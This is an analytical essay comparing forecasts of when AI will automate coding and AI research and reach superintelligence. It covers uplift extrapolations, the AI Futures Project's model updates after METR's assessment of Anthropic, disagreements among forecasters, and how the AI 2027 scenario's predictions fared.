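The simulation uses a fixed projection for the growth of computing power, so faster progress doesn't give the company more chips. For most other quantities, each author chooses a range of plausible values. The simulation runs the loop many times with different values from those ranges, which gives a spread of dates for each author.

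The first milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The second, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), also requires research taste. The third, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), is better than the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The forecasters have to decide how capable an Automated Coder must be. At first they used METR's time horizon for this, but nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon is long enough. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other methods. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The other, which the forecasters prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor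 by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers.

An uplift of 1 means AI doesn't help, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, assumed the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and expected an Automated Coder to need an uplift of 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows how changing one of these inputs affects the date.

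| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Doublings needed | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| The excess doubles every 3.5 months | 4.2 | November 2027 |
| Uplift was already 4 in August 2026 | 2.7 | autumn 2027 |
| Uplift was only 1.04 in August 2026 | 8.9 | spring 2030 |
| An Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | 5.0 | September 2028 |

Both alternative starting points are based on real evidence. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift in spring 2026, while 1.04 is the bottom of the range from METR's study of developers. METR thought its range was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The resulting dates are two and a half years apart, so the biggest uncertainty in this method is how large the uplift is now.

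Kokotajlo was struck that he got nearly the same date from uplift, revenue and time horizons. This agreement is some reason for confidence, but he had guessed the inputs for all three. The authors say they tried not to look at the results while choosing their inputs, but admit they may still have favoured values that confirmed their existing views.

The model rates AI's research taste on the same scale as human researchers'. Lifland assumes that AI's taste improves by 2.3 standard deviations with each year of progress at the 2025 pace, and Kokotajlo assumes 3. Both assume that the best researcher's taste is worth about four times as much as the median researcher's.

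Suppose AI matches the median researcher today and the best researcher is three standard deviations higher. At Lifland's rate, AI would match the best researcher in about 16 months if progress continues at the 2025 pace, and in about eight months if progress is twice as fast. METR's result therefore implies an earlier date even if progress never accelerates again.

### The November update

Lifland and colleagues forecast SAR in several ways, starting from METR's assessment, which they took to mean that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. In the August version of the model, even Kokotajlo's distribution gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

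| Method | Main input | Date for SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent pace continues without speeding up | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Self-reported uplift keeps growing exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | How much of Anthropic's research work AI does at each level of autonomy | late 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | Staff reports of uplift are accurate | December 2027 |
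| Uplift per ECI point | No meaningful automation until a year ago | July 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Software alone can sustain the acceleration | some time in 2027 |
| Full model, filtered | Only simulations in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026 | February 2027 |

The research taste date is September if one allows for uncertainty in the inputs and July if one does not.

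The date implied by labour uplift depends on how much uplift SAR is assumed to need. Anthropic's staff reported a 4-fold uplift in March and a 12-fold uplift in October. If uplift keeps tripling every seven months, it will reach 100-fold in about December 2027 and 300-fold in mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues say that staff may exaggerate their uplift, which would make these dates too early, but also that uplift may grow faster than exponentially, which would make them too late.

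Extrapolating the earlier figures for work done with only high-level supervision, 1% in March and 26% in August, gives a rough check on the date from automation levels. A straight line through them reaches 100% in November 2027, and an S-shaped curve reaches 99% in spring 2027. The last few percent could take much longer than either implies if they contain the work that AI is worst at.

The method based on ECI points assumes that each point has recently added more uplift than the one before, and that this trend will continue. Lifland and colleagues say that the uplift per point *must* have been growing. But in the earlier calculation for Anthropic's models, it rose or fell depending on which score one paired with the fourfold uplift, so this method seems the weakest of the extrapolations.

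The dates are also less independent than they look. Nearly all the methods depend on data about Anthropic, and several use the same staff reports or METR assessment. If Anthropic's recent progress was partly a one-off jump, most of the dates would move later.

#### What filtering the model does

For the last row, Lifland and colleagues kept the August model and discarded every simulation that didn't match METR's estimate. The remaining simulations give a median of February 2027. That is earlier than the date from simply extrapolating taste, because AI's taste already matches a median researcher's in the typical remaining simulation, and because automation speeds up progress further. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the date moved later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most of the simulations that passed the first filter.

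Filtering is a reasonable way to update a model that is roughly right, but here it discards over 96% of the simulations, even from the most aggressive author's version. When a model assigns such a low probability to an event that then appears to happen, its structure may be wrong, and the few runs that match could do so for the wrong reasons. For example, they may combine extreme values for coding and taste when only one needed to be extreme.

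The filter also uses a single number, although METR gave a wide range. If Anthropic's pace rose only 1.3-fold and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI's contribution is about 1.2-fold. If the pace tripled, AI's contribution is 2.1-fold. At the low end, Anthropic would have been roughly where the filter places it in May, but in November.

Taking all of these methods into account, the authors think SAR will probably arrive in 2027, and put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65%, depending on the author. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development substantially. The authors published quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

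They also tried different inputs and changes to the model's structure to find out why it had been wrong. This analysis was highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. One of their top candidate explanations concerns coding by AIs just below the Automated Coder level.

According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the December version predicted full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*, largely because the project had come to expect less speed-up before full automation. If METR is right, that revision was too large.

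### Different forecasters, different events

Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *Quickly, There's No Time* that people who argue about timelines are often predicting dates for different events. The paper separates the arrival of a given capability from its effects on the world and from the point after which human decisions no longer matter. The forecasts below also predict dates for different events, so an average of them would be meaningless.

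| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | SAR | probably in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | TED-AI | 35 to 65% before 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | AI research fully automated | slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| Mowshowitz | SAR | somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI as good as the best humans at AI research | within a couple of years, possibly months |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | by 2030 |
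| Jack Clark | AI that builds its own successor | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Paul Christiano | Superintelligence | about one in three within a year |
| Ajeya Cotra | Superintelligence | within a year *if* the acceleration compounds |
| Ege Erdil | Explosive progress from software alone | 10 to 20% within three years |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | median of 2040 |
| Karthik Tadepalli | Superintelligence | unlikely in 2027 |

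Several of these forecasts are conditional. Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave the one-in-three figure in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), and it applies only if developers don't slow down. Cotra calls her extrapolation naive. It shows what follows if each gain in AI capability keeps speeding up researchers by more than the problems get harder, but it includes no estimate of how likely that is.

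Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, has also made a claim that would be hard to score. Introducing a speech to the International Monetary Fund in October, he wrote in *Import AI 477* that it was evident that the early stages of the singularity had begun. Anthropic itself gives no date. A timeline in its *When AI builds itself* labels the stage at which agents build and train models "20XX?", and the company says this outcome is not inevitable.

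#### Erdil and Kokotajlo

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, says the disagreement with Kokotajlo comes down to whether better AIs could use a fixed stock of chips and data so much more efficiently that they would make about ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to give this a high probability, while Kokotajlo puts the probability above 50%.

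Erdil's median of 2040 is closer to a forecast of 2027 than it sounds. It is for a much broader event than the automation of AI research, and it allows up to a one-in-five chance of explosive progress within three years. Both men agreed that the gap between their probabilities wasn't huge, and that either was high enough to require serious planning.

#### Is AI research like mathematics?

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. He changed his mind largely because of AI's progress in mathematics. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) argues that although models are much better at proving things than at asking good questions or finding new fields to study, this matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand, so a new theory can be worth more to them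 than a thousand settled conjectures, while an AI company mostly wants a recipe that trains better models, whether or not anyone understands why it works.

*AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a variant of the AI Futures Project's model, splits research taste into two skills. One is finding small-scale results that still hold at large scale, which a company can check by running the experiment at that scale. The other is choosing measures that reflect what the company wants, which is much harder to check.

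If both skills improve by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, the variant gives a date of June 2027 for TED-AI. If the second skill improves by only half a standard deviation, the date moves to February 2029. That sixfold slowdown in one skill delays the date by only 20 months because progress on everything else keeps compounding. Assuming no improvement in that skill would give a much later date.

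#### A case for later dates

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, had at first largely endorsed METR's findings but came to think people were reading too much into them. METR studied progress towards automating AI research. People with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from SAR to TED-AI, because they expect AI to need data from fields where it can't check its own work. METR's evidence gives them no reason to change their minds about that step.

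Tadepalli also questions the large uplifts that Anthropic's staff report. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should be more willing to fire 98% of its researchers, or to lose 91% of its experiment compute, than to give up its best models. Tadepalli suspects that few of Anthropic's researchers would accept either trade.

OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question. The median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues, or 30% of their team's compute, to keep using the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies an uplift of about 1.3.

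The calculation is consistent with a parallelism exponent of about 0.5. Cutting the staff by 40% reduces output to 0.6<sup>0.5</sup>, or 0.77, of what it was, so the AI has to make the remaining researchers 1.3 times as fast to compensate. An exponent of 0.75 would raise that speedup to about 1.5 and lower the share of staff that Anthropic should be willing to fire from 98% to about 93%, which still sounds absurd.

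But OpenAI's researchers were comparing the latest models with GPT-5.2, rather than with no AI. If GPT-5.2 already made them 1.5 times as fast, the total uplift would be about twofold. Tadepalli expects the true figure to be only slightly above 1.3. The answers are good evidence against a sevenfold gain from the latest models alone, but weaker evidence about the total uplift.

Tadepalli also argues that if the best internal models gave a company a decisive advantage in research, Google DeepMind should have fallen further behind. Instead, it returned to the frontier with Gemini 4, which narrowed the gap with OpenAI and Anthropic within six months. It did so even though its own reports on automation resemble OpenAI's more than METR's description of Anthropic.

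Mowshowitz thinks the new dates are a move in the right direction, but that some people are overreacting and others should have changed their dates months ago, when the companies themselves described the same thing. If nobody slows down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to SAR by the end of 2028.

### Forecasts that extended the wrong trend

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the past 18 months of results and found that most forecasters had underestimated the pace of AI progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders expected slightly faster progress than occurred, and what they predicted for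 the next six months usually took between six and 18. Todd's own forecasts from March 2025 were also too slow, because he assumed that existing trends would continue at the same rate.

Cotra made the same mistake in her 2020 forecast from compute thresholds and in her January forecast of time horizons. For the January forecast, the trend since 2019 implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and she raised that only to 24 hours in case growth had sped up.

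In August 2025, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* extrapolated AI time horizons using a doubling time of 170 days. At that rate, AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in four years, or about 8.6 doublings. At the more recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, the same 8.6 doublings would take 31 months, moving the date from August 2029 to early 2028.

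The AI Futures Project corrected a similar error in April 2026, when its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He shortened the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four, after METR changed its tasks and newer models stayed on the faster trend. He also lowered the 80% horizon that an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. This second change shortens the forecast by 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate, and is based on his judgement of how capable a model with a given horizon is, not on the trend.

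Trends can also differ between kinds of work by more than forecasters expect. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt writes that he had expected time horizons on easily checked software tasks to be about four times as long as METR's, but they turned out to be around twenty times as long.

### Forecasts that assumed a bottleneck

Redwood Research's 2025 forecast also assumed that AI research might start speeding up substantially once models could do month-long tasks. Naam's extrapolation put the best model's 80% horizon in September 2026 at about 27 hours, a sixth of a working month, yet METR judged that Anthropic's pace had already doubled. If METR is right, the forecast underestimated how much partly automated research speeds up progress, which is a separate error from misjudging the trend in horizons.

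The AI Futures Project probably made the same kind of error in its December model when it reduced the speed-up it expected before full coding automation. Several later adjustments also pushed the forecast dates later. In August, the project began to simulate the time needed to retrain a model before a new algorithm can help, which lowered the modelled chance of rapid progress after automation. Lifland moved his forecast later to allow for data shortages and mistakes in the model. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too high, and lowered it to 60%.

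Each of these adjustments was defensible. Lifland had a good precedent, since the model behind *AI 2027* had given December 2028 for a superhuman coder while his own median was 2030, and by August he thought 2030 looked more accurate. Three months later, the METR assessment suggested that the newer model had forecast progress that was too slow. Forecasters who add time for unknown problems should perhaps also allow for unknown factors that could speed progress up.

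Anthropic may also have added experiment compute, so it is too early to conclude that the bottlenecks don't exist. Tadepalli calculates that growing this compute at twice its usual rate would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast.

### How close was AI 2027?

*AI 2027* depicts AI advancing from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says the authors wanted to work through what would happen step by step because few existing scenarios did so plausibly. They have said that the scenario was faster than their median forecasts when they published it, so those forecasts aren't necessarily wrong if progress is slower than in the scenario.

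*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. At that rate, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. A preliminary update in July raised the figure to 75%. By August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put it at 70 to 90%, depending on which measures one includes and how one combines them.

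The scenario's section on early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", held up well. Its predictions for mid-2026 were less accurate. The authors had expected China to merge its leading AI projects and make a national push for compute, which doesn't seem to have happened. The least accurate prediction was about how prominent AI would be in a public opinion survey, though the authors suspect they chose a bad survey question.

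The results were most confusing for AI's speed-up of research, the measure most relevant to self-improvement. In the February grading, the speed-up had reached only 17% of what the scenario predicted, but in November Lifland and colleagues calculated that it was five months ahead of the scenario. Some of the change is real growth during 2026, but much of it comes from replacing their own earlier estimates with METR's assessment. The difference shows how poorly anyone could measure the speed-up before METR got access to Anthropic's data, and METR's estimate is also very uncertain.

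Naam reaches the opposite conclusion from data on the length of real tasks. At 80% success, the horizons in *AI 2027* are 111 times as long as those OpenAI measured in its own work, and 114 times as long as Google's. Greenblatt, however, puts the gap between METR's tasks and randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies at only a factor of two or three. The two comparisons use different methods and no one has reconciled them, so it is still unclear whether *AI 2027* was too fast on this measure.

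### Forecasts that can't be scored yet

In a 2025 pilot study, METR asked experts and superforecasters how likely AI progress was to accelerate threefold by 2029. The median expert said 20%, and the median superforecaster said 8%. METR's October 2026 estimate for Anthropic was a twofold acceleration. With about three years left, that makes 8% look low, although the estimate covers only one company and a threefold acceleration hasn't clearly happened anywhere.

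The Brier score, a common way to grade such forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. If the threefold acceleration happens, the experts score 0.64 and the superforecasters 0.85. If it doesn't, they score 0.04 and 0.006. The superforecasters would therefore beat the experts by only about 0.03 if they are right, but trail them by about 0.21 if they are wrong.

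The AI Futures Project's 4% is also less certain than it seems, because nobody observes the speed-up directly. If later evidence shows that AI made Anthropic 1.2 times as fast rather than 1.7, the August model was much closer than its authors now believe, and the November update was a mistake. The LessWrong forecast of 2033 will take even longer to test.

Some forecasts can be checked sooner. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil expects that by then AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.
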